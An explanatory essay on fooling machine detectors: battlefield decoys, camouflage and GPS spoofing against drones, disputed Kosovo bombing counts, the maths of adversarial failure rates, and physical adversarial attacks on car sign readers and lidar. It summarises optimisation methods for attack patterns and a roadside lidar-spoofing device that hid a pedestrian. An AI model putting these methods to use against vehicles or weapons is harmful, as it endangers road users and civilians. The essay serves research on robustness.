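### Dummies, hot balloons and foam drones

A decoy aims to cause the opposite error by giving the enemy something false to attack. A good one fools both people and software because it copies the features both look for. The Russians have painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at their bases, apparently to draw missiles onto empty concrete. In November 2026, *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) reported mannequins in Russian trenches. The Polish broadcaster's report raises only the possibility that AI systems would be fooled, saying they "could mistake" a mannequin for a soldier.

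A plain mannequin would be a poor decoy at night because a thermal camera would show it at the same temperature as the trench. Robitaille writes that dummy vehicles often fail to give off convincing heat, that radar software can pick up differences in how a real vehicle and its copy reflect radio waves, and that microphones can reveal the absence of engine noise. Manufacturers have responded by adding false signatures. Inflatech sells an inflatable rocket launcher made of synthetic silk, with built-in heat sources and a radar reflection meant to match the real vehicle's.

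A decoy's setting also affects how convincing it is. During the 1999 Kosovo war, Robitaille notes, Serbian forces put some inflatable bridges where there were no roads, which made them less believable. A pilot can work out that a bridge without a road is suspicious, but a detector will use that clue only if it learned to in training.

Some decoys do not need to look like the weapons they imitate. Since 2024 Russia has mixed unarmed drones into its air attacks, including the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar strongly back towards its source, so a cheap foam aircraft can resemble an armed Shahed attack drone on a radar screen. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) cites media reports that such decoys made up half of the drones in these attacks. Russia presumably thinks they achieve something, since it keeps building so many,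 but that is only indirect evidence that they work. Maurin does not report how many interceptors Ukraine fired at them.

Maurin describes one case where the effect was visible, from his service in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk in January 2025. The Ukrainians did not know who held a certain trench, but they knew the Russians were listening to their radio. Maurin radioed for help, pretending to be in the trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner, come out of a bunker and search the trench. The call had made the Russians reveal that they held the position.

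Maurin deceived human listeners. He has since founded a company that makes electronic decoys, and he would like armies to use such tricks against automated classifiers too. But he writes that their effect on classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result". He expects a new false signature to work only briefly at best, because a system trained on confirmed examples of the fake can learn to label it.

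Sound can serve the same purpose as radio. Ryan and Singer report that before an attack on a trench near Lyptsi in December 2024, Ukrainian drones dropped speakers behind Russian lines that played recordings of Ukrainian voices. The Ukrainians took the trench, but they also attacked from an unexpected direction with dozens of armed ground robots, so we can't tell how much the voices contributed. In *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army*, Trevithick (2026) reports that deception is becoming a primary task for uncrewed machines in the US Army's plans.

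### False positions

Spoofed navigation works further from the target. A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the timing of faint radio signals, and a nearby transmitter that imitates those signals can make it calculate the wrong position. This affects the receiver whether or not the weapon has a learned detector. A drone may then search the wrong stretch of road and miss its target. A weapon that flies to fixed coordinates may go to the wrong place and hit whatever is there.

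Jamming is cruder because it drowns out the real signal instead of imitating it. Ukraine's switch to camera-based navigation for its long-range drones is decent indirect evidence that jamming was working. In the France 24 report, Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, describes a wider pattern in which better electronic warfare pushed developers towards drones that could operate without a radio link. Such drones depend more on their cameras, which gives armies more opportunity to deceive them with paint and tyres.

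### Kosovo, where pilots did the looking

None of this shows that software is easier to fool than people. To compare them, we need to know how people perform when an enemy is trying to deceive them. The best-documented case is from 1999, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, from 24 March, to make its president, Slobodan Milošević, end his campaign against Kosovo's Albanians. Some of the strikes targeted Yugoslav army vehicles in Kosovo. Yugoslav troops dispersed, dug in, parked tanks between buildings, stopped travelling in the open and put out dummies.

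How much equipment NATO hit has been in dispute ever since.

| Count | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO's review, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Wrecks confirmed on the ground | 26 | 12 | Not stated |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

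CBS News reported that NATO lowered the wartime figures after finding that pilots had hit some targets more than once and that others were decoys. The more serious dispute is over the gap between NATO's revised count and the wreckage. *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (Dejevsky, 2000) describes an internal US Air Force report, obtained by Newsweek, that logged 58 accurate strikes, against the 744 that NATO had "confirmed" at the end of the war. Reporters had already been doubtful. The Independent's *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato* described a 400-mile tour of heavily bombed areas on which its correspondent found no grounds to dispute the Yugoslav army's low figures.

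Rebecca Grant, who had consulted for the US Air Force on its analysis of the war, defended NATO's count in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000). The reviewers accepted a pilot's claim only if at least one other source supported it, such as cockpit video or a satellite photograph, and they rejected nearly half of the claims. The Yugoslavs had until 20 June to withdraw, with about a hundred heavy transporters to carry damaged tanks away, and the team that looked for wrecks did not start until early July. The document behind the Newsweek story was a working draft by one part of the survey team, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks*.

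Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different categories of vehicle. The British government explained in a written answer to Parliament (Hansard, 2000) that the 26 wrecks in the first column were 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns. NATO's 93 includes both kinds of vehicle, so it should be compared with the 26, not with Newsweek's 14. The Yugoslav figures are also unreliable, at least for personnel carriers, because the army admitted losing six and NATO found 12 wrecks.

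That still leaves 67 tanks and guns for which NATO had other evidence but no wreck. Grant's explanation, that the Yugoslavs hauled them away, is possible. But a second source guards less well against decoys than against a pilot's faulty memory, because cockpit video can confirm that a bomb hit something shaped like a tank, which could be a good dummy. Yugoslavia's declarations under a regional arms-control agreement don't resolve the matter, because the number of battle tanks they listed fell by only nine, from 1,025 in 1999 to 1,016 in 2000, and NATO had found 14 tank wrecks.

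The Independent gave the fullest breakdown of the tank claims. NATO examined 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns:

- 26 had left a wreck that the survey team found.
- 67 had support from several other sources.
- 19 were duplicate reports.
- 60 were impossible to confirm.
- Nine had hit decoys.

The nine decoys account for 5 percent of the 181 strikes. If all 60 unconfirmed strikes had also hit decoys, the share would be 38 percent, and it could be higher still if some of the supported claims were decoys too. Across all kinds of vehicle, Grant reports 25 decoys among 1,102 validated strikes, or about 2 percent. These figures give some idea of how much of NATO's effort the decoys absorbed, but they don't measure how easily a decoy fooled a pilot, because nobody recorded how many decoys the pilots saw and rejected.

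Hiding probably protected more vehicles than decoys did. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, estimated that Yugoslavia had 350 tanks in Kosovo. Even if we accept all 93 of NATO's strikes and count the self-propelled guns among them as tanks, about three-quarters of the tanks went through 78 days of bombing without a confirmed hit. Deception doesn't fully explain this, because bad weather, a shortage of aircraft over Kosovo and the high altitude from which pilots bombed also protected the tanks.

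### Are people harder to fool than detectors?

People are very probably better than detectors at recognising striped trucks. Humphreys says that a human can easily see through the paint, and the photographs seem to support him. Similarly, observers in 2023 did not understand why Russia had put tyres on its bombers, but they easily recognised the bombers. People know what a truck is apart from its paint, whereas a detector may have relied on the paint without its developers knowing. Still, Humphreys's statement is an expert's judgement. A proper comparison would show the same painted and unpainted vehicles to drone operators and to detectors, at the same distance and for the same time, and count the errors of each.

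Decoys, by contrast, have long fooled people. Robitaille writes that in a 1987 NATO exercise, a decoy that imitated several kinds of signature fooled a helicopter pilot from 200 metres away. Software could have an advantage here, because image recognition can detect small faults in a dummy's texture, shadows or shape and combine them with heat and radar data that a person would struggle to interpret together. The CSIS finding on Ukrainian recognition software also suggests such an advantage. In both accounts, the advantage depends on developers having suitable examples. A detector trained only on real tanks and empty fields has not learned to distinguish a tank from a good copy, and may give the copy a very high score.

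The Pentagon's comparison of Maven with human analysts doesn't show whose performance drops more when disguises are used. Ryan and Singer quote a 2003 RAND report's observation that there is "relatively little scientific literature on military deception", and controlled comparisons of people and machines are even rarer.

Drones like the Hornet combine software with a human operator, and which one acts first affects which deceptions succeed. If the software searches and the operator approves attacks, the operator can reject an inflatable tank that the software has flagged, provided the video is clear enough and there is time to study it. Human approval can therefore reduce attacks on decoys, but it does not help find targets the software misses, such as a striped truck, unless the operator is also watching the road.

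## Why does an opponent change what a failure rate means?

A failure rate is an average over the situations tested. In war, the enemy chooses many of the situations a weapon faces, so the weapon's failure rate depends partly on what the enemy does. Suppose a drone's detector misses 2 percent of undisguised vehicles and 40 percent of disguised ones. A developer who tested it only on undisguised vehicles would correctly report a failure rate of 2 percent. The same detector would miss 21 percent of all vehicles if the enemy disguised half of them, and 5.8 percent if it disguised a tenth.

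The same arithmetic can show which of two systems is better. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, reproduced a comparison between an undefended image classifier and one trained to resist a particular attack. The training reduced its accuracy on ordinary images, so the defended classifier was better only if attackers were present at least 7.1 percent of the time. Choosing between the two therefore meant guessing how often an attacker would be present.

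### The ordinary rate and the adversarial rate

To compare failures with and without an opponent, we need a fixed distribution of situations and a loss, which is a number for how badly the system did in each. When counting failures, the loss is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. There are then two averages:

- The ordinary rate is the average loss over situations drawn from the fixed distribution.
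- The adversarial rate is the average of the worst loss that an opponent can cause in each situation, using only the changes it is allowed to make.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) calls these the expected risk and the adversarial risk. In the paper, the opponent may replace an image with any other realistic image within a small distance of it. A truck crew's allowed changes might be whatever nets, branches and paint it can put on the truck in an hour.

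The adversarial failure rate is at least as high as the ordinary rate if the opponent is allowed to do nothing. Suppose L(x) is the loss in situation x, and A(x) is the set of all versions of x that the opponent can produce. If A(x) includes x itself, the largest loss in A(x) is at least L(x). This is true of every situation, so it is also true of the average. Gilmer and colleagues call doing nothing the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits an ordinary input and hopes for a mistake. They noted that many published defences increased errors on unaltered images, which made this attack more successful.

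A real opponent may not find its best option. If a crew paints its truck in a pattern that the detector has since been trained to recognize, the drone may detect the truck more easily than if the crew had left it green. So actual attempts at deception can produce a lower miss rate than the ordinary one, even though the adversarial rate, which assumes the opponent's best option, is never lower.

Testers who play the opponent can also miss the best attack, which makes the failure rate they measure too low. Uesato and colleagues used stronger attacks to re-test published defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to make a model err. One defended classifier's accuracy fell from 75 percent under the original evaluation's attack to 0 under the new one. Another's fell from 75 percent to below 10. Only adversarial training, in which a model is trained on attacked images, held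 up, with accuracy of roughly 47 percent. A test with any particular attacker therefore gives only a minimum for the failure rate under attack, and the true rate may be far higher.

### What changes between a car and a weapon

A car's ordinary failure rate from crash data does not set a minimum for a weapon's adversarial rate. The proof that the adversarial rate is at least as high as the ordinary rate compares one system with itself, in one set of situations, under one definition of error. Moving from a robotaxi to an attack drone changes all three. The robotaxi may have lidar, radar and the option of slowing down when its software's confidence is low, while the drone may have one camera and a few seconds to act. The robotaxi encounters buses and jaywalkers, while the drone encounters treelines. Failure means hitting a pedestrian for the robotaxi and missing a tank for the drone.

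The proof shows that the drone's miss rate against an enemy who makes the best use of nets is at least as high as its miss rate against the same vehicles without nets. Either rate could be higher or lower than the rate at which a robotaxi misses pedestrians.

Even for a single weapon, the failure rate depends heavily on what counts as an opportunity to fail. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Scharre reports that these made up 18 percent of Patriot's 11 engagements, a share that Army investigators called unacceptable. But with 60 Patriot batteries in the field and 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties, the batteries had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. The failure rate per chance was around one in a million or lower. Both figures are correct, but neither can be compared with crashes per million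 miles.

### Decoys and an unchanged detector

An enemy wants a weapon to make the kinds of errors that help the enemy, and other kinds may become more or less common as a side effect.

In a second invented example, a detector searches an area with 20 real targets and 1,000 civilian objects, such as cars and tractors. It flags 90 percent of the targets and 1 percent of the civilian objects. The enemy then puts out 40 decoys, and the detector flags 80 percent of them.

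| Object | Number present | Number flagged | Share of detections without decoys | Share of detections with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real target | 20 | 18 | 64% | 30% |
| Civilian object | 1,000 | 10 | 36% | 17% |
| Decoy | 40 | 32 | None | 53% |
| Total | 1,060 | 60 | 28 detections | 60 detections |

Without decoys, 18 of 28 detections are correct (64 percent). With decoys, 18 of 60 are correct (30 percent). The detector responds to every target and every civilian object exactly as before. The share of correct detections falls because it depends on how many targets, civilian objects and decoys are present, and the enemy has added decoys.

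The detector still flags ten civilian objects, although the civilian row falls from 36 percent of detections to 17 percent. If the army attacks every detection, it hits the same ten. An army with only 28 munitions, choosing at random among the 60 detections, would hit about 15 decoys, eight real targets and five civilian objects.

Hiding can have the opposite effect and increase the number of civilian objects flagged. Suppose the enemy covers its tanks with nets, and the army lowers its detection threshold to find them again. If the detector now flags 3 percent of the 1,000 civilian objects instead of 1 percent, it flags 30 instead of 10. In both cases the enemy only wanted to protect its tanks, and the effect on civilians depended on how the army using the detector reacted.

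### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a weapon goes through n trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that would still produce no failures one time in twenty. For small p, the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The failure rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 test flights without a failure, this limit is about 1 percent.

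Waymo's cars have driven 50 million driverless miles without a death. Under the rule, this shows only that their rate is below about three deaths over that distance, compared with about one for human drivers.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that future trials will resemble them. An enemy who studies the weapon breaks the second assumption. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) give an extreme example in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They trained networks to tell apart pictures of two kinds of German traffic sign, and a typical network got about 98.5 percent of new pictures right. But a small, calculated change to the pixels could make it misread 77 percent of them. They then made 2,000 random changes to each vulnerable picture, up to twice as large as the calculated one. The network labeled more than 99 percent of these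 pictures correctly all 2,000 times.

By the rule of three, a random change of that size would fool the network on one of those pictures less than about 0.15 percent of the time. That bound is correct, but deliberately chosen changes had already fooled the network on every one of those pictures.

### Do ordinary errors predict deliberate ones?

The strongest argument that benign failures can teach us about deception comes from research on noisy images. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that errors on images with random noise and errors under attack are signs of the same weakness.

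Their argument is geometrical. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Somewhere in that space is a boundary beyond which the classifier gives the wrong label. Random noise moves the point in a random direction, and very little of the movement is towards the boundary. An attacker can move it straight there. If the boundary is flat, the error rate in noise determines how far away it is:

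distance = −σ × Φ⁻¹(error rate)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each number, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 0.1 and the classifier errs on 1 percent of noisy versions, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations away, a distance of about 0.23. A typical noisy version is about 5.5 away from the original (0.1 × √3,072). So even when the classifier errs on only 1 percent of noisy versions, an attacker can cause an error with a change more than 20 times smaller than the typical noise.

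Earlier theory had suggested the same. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) showed that, for flat boundaries, the gap between the sizes of random and chosen changes needed to cause an error grows with the square root of the number of values in the input. Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the analysis to curved boundaries and to cases between purely random changes and changes an attacker chooses freely. An army that can repaint a truck but can't control the light or the camera angle is loosely in one of these in-between cases.

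Ford and colleagues found that the nearest error was usually about as far away as the formula predicts, even though neural networks don't have flat boundaries. Training on noisy images and training on attacked images each improved robustness to both noise and attacks. Testing with noise also exposed bad defences, since several published methods that had only made attacks harder to compute did not improve robustness to noise.

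Later experiments support the link mostly in one direction. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of training classifiers and found, in one representative test, that protection against an opponent also protected against random changes, but not the reverse. An ordinary classifier kept the right label under about 98 percent of small random changes, but its accuracy under strong attacks was 0. Training on random noise raised the 98 percent to 99 but left accuracy under attack at practically 0. Adversarial training, which uses examples altered to fool the classifier, raised the two figures to more than 99 percent and nearly 50 percent, though accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95 percent to 84.

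This is consistent with Ford and colleagues' geometric analysis. If a classifier is observed to get 1 percent of noisy inputs wrong, that implies an attacker can find an error nearby, but an error rate too low to observe doesn't imply that the classifier is safe. Sutton and colleagues proved that, near a flat boundary, the number of random trials needed to find the weakness can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

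Other researchers doubt that the link is general. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2019) tested classifiers on common disturbances such as blur and rotation, and concluded that robustness to these is independent of robustness to attacks. The most relevant study for weapons is *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), because it tested 61 object detectors and not just classifiers. It found no correlation between how well they withstood attacks and how well they coped with ordinary disturbances such as fog and motion blur. But the scores under the worst disturbances were too low to support much of a conclusion, and the attacks were not designed for detectors.

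Improving one kind of robustness can damage another. In Ford and colleagues' tests, adversarial training cut accuracy on images with severely altered contrast from about 85 percent to 55 percent. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) found that adversarial training can make models rely more on spurious features, which are clues that happen to accompany an object in the training data. A detector trained to resist deception could therefore fail more often when the scenery changes.

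Driving failures are even less like these experiments, because they involve real objects, such as an articulated bus, rather than random noise. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that robustness to artificial disturbances did not carry over to real changes in the data. The bus and the Air Force's missile pictures are good reasons to suspect that an enemy could fool similar detectors. But a detector with few ordinary failures may be just as easy to fool, so a low crash rate is little evidence that it would resist deception.

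### What a realistic opponent can do

Most of these experiments let the opponent adjust every pixel as long as the changes stay small. A truck crew, by contrast, cannot edit the drone's video, but it can make physical changes as large and obvious as it likes.

Gilmer and colleagues objected to this mismatch in 2018. They counted well over fifty papers that studied small changes to ordinary images, often in the name of security, but found no compelling real case in which an attacker's changes had to be undetectable. They asked researchers to describe a realistic threat model that states what an attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources the attacker has.

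In war, these questions separate opponents who would otherwise look alike. A crew hiding a truck needs the detector to give it any label that doesn't lead to an attack, while the maker of a dummy tank needs the label "tank". A white-box attacker knows everything about the detector, perhaps from a captured drone, whereas a black-box attacker has no access to its inner workings. The hidden truck must still drive and carry its load, but the dummy only has to look like a tank to the sensor.

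Attackers often do better with an easy attack than a clever one. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a stop sign that researchers alter with carefully designed stickers to fool a self-driving car. Knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) similarly argue in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* that an adversarial patch used for military deception should outperform cheap camouflage and decoys.

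Crude attacks can also defeat good defences. Gilmer and colleagues tested what was then the best defended classifier of handwritten digits, which its designers had protected against small changes to many pixels but not against lines. They drew a line across each digit at a random position and angle, leaving the digit easy to read. Half the time, they caused an error within six attempts, without knowing anything about the classifier's inner workings.

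Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed with part of its argument. His colleagues held that a classifier that makes more errors on ordinary inputs should generally be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that the number of possible errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. An error that almost never occurs by chance can be very useful to an attacker who knows how to produce it. His view fits the traffic-sign results better and gives another reason not to treat an accident rate as a measure of security. He also thought it was usually unrealistic to assume that attackers are either never or always present, which is why the share of deceptive encounters matters so much.

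### When both sides adapt

Gilmer and colleagues also asked who moves first. If the attacker commits to a disguise first, the defender can collect examples and train on them, but if the defender commits to a detector first, the attacker can look for its weaknesses. In a long war the two sides take turns, as they may be doing with the zebra stripes on Russian trucks.

The miss rates in the first example therefore apply only to a particular time. Suppose that for six months the drones miss 40 percent of disguised vehicles, and the enemy disguises 80 percent of its vehicles. The drones miss 32.4 percent of all vehicles. The army then retrains its detector, the miss rate on disguised vehicles falls to 5 percent, and the enemy disguises only 20 percent of its vehicles. The overall miss rate falls to 2.6 percent. If both periods have the same number of encounters, the average for the year is 17.5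 percent, which doesn't describe either period and poorly predicts the miss rate against a new disguise.

Predictability makes a weapon easier to exploit. Scharre uses the term "behavioral hacking" for exploiting a system's predictable behaviour without breaking into its software. A car that responds the same way to the same scene is easier to test and repair, but an enemy who finds a scene that makes a weapon respond wrongly can recreate that scene.

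He also warns that a failure in one autonomous weapon may recur in every other weapon of the same type. An average failure rate can hide this danger. If 100 drones each have an independent 2 percent chance of missing their target, about two will miss, and there is practically no chance that all of them will. If instead there is a 2 percent chance that the enemy has a disguise that defeats the drones' shared software, and they otherwise never miss, the average miss rate is still 2 percent, but either all 100 drones hit or all 100 miss.

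Shared software also undermines the rule of three. If 300 identical drones succeed against the same disguise under the same conditions, the result is closer to one trial repeated 300 times than to 300 independent trials, and it provides little evidence of how the drones would perform against the next disguise.

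## Have physical adversarial attacks worked on real cars?

Crash records show how cars fail when nobody is trying to fool them. Reports from Ukraine describe people trying to fool drones, but almost nobody has counted the results. Researchers who attack car software can measure how well a sign reader or laser sensor works, then put something deceptive in front of it and measure again. The system, the setting and the definition of failure stay the same, so the difference shows how much the deception affects performance.

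Physical adversarial attacks have fooled the sign-recognition systems of a few production cars, and one made a self-driving test vehicle hit an obstacle at walking pace. Many others failed when researchers tested them on a complete car.

### Making a pattern that survives the drive

A moving car's camera sees a road sign grow from a few pixels to a few hundred, tilt as the car approaches, and change colour with the light. Early adversarial images often stopped working after small changes like these. In 2017 Athalye and colleagues proposed what became the usual remedy, called expectation over transformation. As Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues explain in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), the attacker looks for a pattern that works on average over many simulated views, rather than in a single picture:

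choose the pattern p that minimises the average, over views t, of loss(model(t(p)))

Each view t is a combination of angle, distance and lighting. The loss is low when the model makes the error the attacker wants. A program changes the pattern slightly, keeps changes that lower the average loss across views, and repeats. Researchers often add other requirements, such as using only colours that a printer can reproduce.

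Carmakers do not publish their software, so outsiders usually optimise a pattern against a stand-in model and hope that it also fools the real one. A pattern that fools both is said to transfer, and much of the disagreement about attacks on cars is over how often that happens.

### From altered stop signs to a production car

In July 2017 Eykholt and colleagues published stop signs with stickers that made image classifiers misread them. The same month, Lu and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* that a moving car sees a sign from many distances and angles, so a pattern that fools it in a few views will fail in most. But that December Lu's group published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, and in 2018 Eykholt's group made a detector miss a stop sign outdoors, with a reported success rate of 63.5 percent at up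 to 30 feet.

Those experiments used research models. Morgulis and colleagues, who worked for the car-electronics company Harman, tested a production car whose software they could not inspect. They generated about 1,500 altered speed-limit signs, showed them on a television, photographed them from various angles, and kept the ones that also fooled a second classifier. They printed some of these at full size and placed them among ordinary signs on a test track in the Negev desert. Then they drove laps at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded the output of the car's sign reader.

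About 40 percent of the printed adversarial signs fooled the car. The car misread some as a different speed limit, and others froze its sign reader for about a minute, which the researchers also counted as a success. They had printed only the most promising signs, so the 40 percent doesn't show how often an arbitrary altered sign would work. An attacker has no reason to use an arbitrary sign, though, because the successful ones worked on almost every lap and anyone who has found one can print copies.

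Also in 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab published a study of Tesla's Autopilot. According to Morgulis and colleagues, the lab switched on a Tesla's automatic wipers by showing visual noise on a screen in front of the car. It also found that heavily blurring a lane marking could make the car miss it, and that stickers on the road could create a false lane, although nobody had yet shown the false lane in real driving conditions. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites later work by Sato and colleagues, in which patterns on the road surface made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could have reacted.

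### Four cars on a rooftop

Tests on one car cannot show how widely an attack works. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) carried out the first large measurement of attacks on commercial sign readers in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four 2023 or 2024 models, all from the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States, and agreed with the manufacturers not to identify them.

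The researchers tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. For each kind of sign, they reproduced three published attacks and optimised each attack against two stand-in models, which gave six altered versions. They drove each car past the signs it could read, three times per sign, at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have.

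| Car | Sign | Does the car remember a sign's position? | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6 percent when they transferred the attacks to other models. The attack with the best reported transfer rate, almost 90 percent, failed on every car, even though its inventors had said it fooled a commercial vehicle.

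The 6.67 percent is an average over all the attacks, including ineffective ones. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign from C2 could buy or rent that model, try all six versions and use one that works. For such an attacker, the more useful result is that at least one attack worked on one of the five sign-reading functions. All of the attacks came from earlier papers, and nobody had tuned them to these cars. Morgulis and colleagues screened about 1,500 candidates before printing any, which may partly explain their higher success rate. However, they also tested a different car and mostly wanted it to misread signs rather than miss them.

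Three runs per combination are too few for precise rates. Here "100 percent" means three successes out of three, which an attack that works 40 percent of the time would still achieve in about 6 percent of such tests. The researchers explained that each car already took more than two hours to test and that the light would have changed during a longer session.

Even so, the experiment shows that performance on ordinary signs can be a poor guide to performance against deception. All four cars displayed every unaltered sign in every run, so C2 appeared to read stop signs as well as C1. But two of the six printed patterns defeated C2's stop-sign reader every time, while none defeated C1's.

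### A remembered sign is hard to hide

Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four cars (C2, C3 and C4) unexpectedly behaved as though a sign were still there after it had been removed. They showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, took the sign away, waited for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Ordinary object tracking usually drops a missing object within about three seconds, but these cars stored the sign's position until they had passed it.

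This memory makes hiding a sign much harder than faking one. Suppose a car has m separate chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and an attack works at each chance with probability x. If the chances are independent:

- hiding a real sign works with probability x^m, because one correct detection is enough for the car to remember the sign
- faking a sign works with probability 1 − (1 − x)^m, because one false detection is enough

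If an attack works half the time and has five chances, hiding a sign succeeds in about 3 percent of approaches and faking one in about 97 percent. Wang and colleagues applied the same reasoning to their measurements of published attacks. One hiding attack fooled its target detector in 57 percent of video frames on average, but would hide the sign from a car with this memory in less than 7 percent of approaches.

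Memory cannot fully explain the rooftop results, however. C1 resisted all six attacks without such memory, while C2, the only car that any attack fooled, had it. The researchers call memory one potential major factor, but they could not inspect the cars' software to look for others.

A later attack fits the prediction that fake signs are easier. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes using an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or graffiti to people but that software takes for stop or speed-limit signs. The paper reports a 97 percent success rate against the sign readers of two leading car brands. In simulation, the fake stop signs caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time.

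Drones that lock on to a target may have a similar asymmetry. If one confident detection is enough for a lock, a decoy has to fool the detector only once, but netting has to prevent detection for as long as the target is in the drone's view.

### Does a fooled detector cause a crash?

A sign reader that only informs the driver can't cause a crash by itself. In a self-driving car, a detection error affects the car's movement only if it gets through tracking, planning and control. In an earlier study by most of the same team, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed printed adversarial stop signs from 45 metres down to 4 metres and measured how often detectors missed them at each distance. They then fed those miss rates into a simulated car with a standard tracker, planner and controller, and drove it towards a stop sign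 at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

None of the published attacks made the car run the stop sign, though the best one made its detector miss the sign about 71 percent of the time overall. Most of the misses happened at distances where they did not affect whether the car stopped. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres away, one detector still found the altered sign in 90 percent of frames, so the tracker was reliably following the sign before the car had to brake.

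The researchers then redesigned the attacks to concentrate on the distances that determine whether the car stops. The share of runs in which the car ran the sign rose by about 70 percentage points on average. For this redesign, the researchers needed to know how the car's detector works, the car's braking distance, and roughly how long its tracker retains an object. An attacker could estimate the braking distance for almost any vehicle.

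The earlier failures were also specific to stop signs. When the same researchers simulated a pedestrian wearing a T-shirt with an adversarial pattern, the original shirt led to collisions in 47 percent of runs on average, and the redesigned one in 82 percent. The simulated car relied on a camera and fairly old detectors, so these are poor estimates for a robotaxi that also has lidar and radar. But they show that even before the redesign, an attack could affect the behavior of the whole car.

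Other parts of a car's software can override a fooled model. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked three driving programs in a simulator, using patterns optimised with full knowledge of each program's vision model. Patterns meant to stop the car often worked across programs, but those meant to steer it off course were less successful. Two of the programs compared the model's planned path with the next GPS point on the route and ignored the plan if it pointed too far away from that point.

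Later stages of a car's software can also make an error worse. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, stress that fooling one component does not guarantee physical harm, but they also describe how prediction software could make a false vehicle more dangerous. Current equipment has difficulty creating a convincing false object within five metres of a car. If an attacker instead creates a false moving vehicle farther away, the software may predict that it will cross the car's path, and the car may brake hard to avoid it.

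The Tempe crash involved a similar chain of errors without an attacker, because Uber's software kept discarding the pedestrian's past positions. It lacked the kind of tracking memory that now makes it hard to hide a stop sign from a car.

### Lasers aimed at moving cars

Many robotaxis use lidar alongside cameras, and a printed pattern that fools a camera may not affect the lidar. But lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, so an attacker can deceive it by sending pulses of their own. Until recently, researchers had mostly demonstrated this spoofing indoors or on vehicles moving at 5 km/h or less.

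Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside device that could find and follow the lidar on a car travelling at 60 km/h from 110 metres away, which they described in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in February 2025. They used it to hide a pedestrian standing beside the lane. Against one recent lidar, the attack succeeded at least 96 percent of the time until the car was 20 metres from the pedestrian, roughly its braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time.

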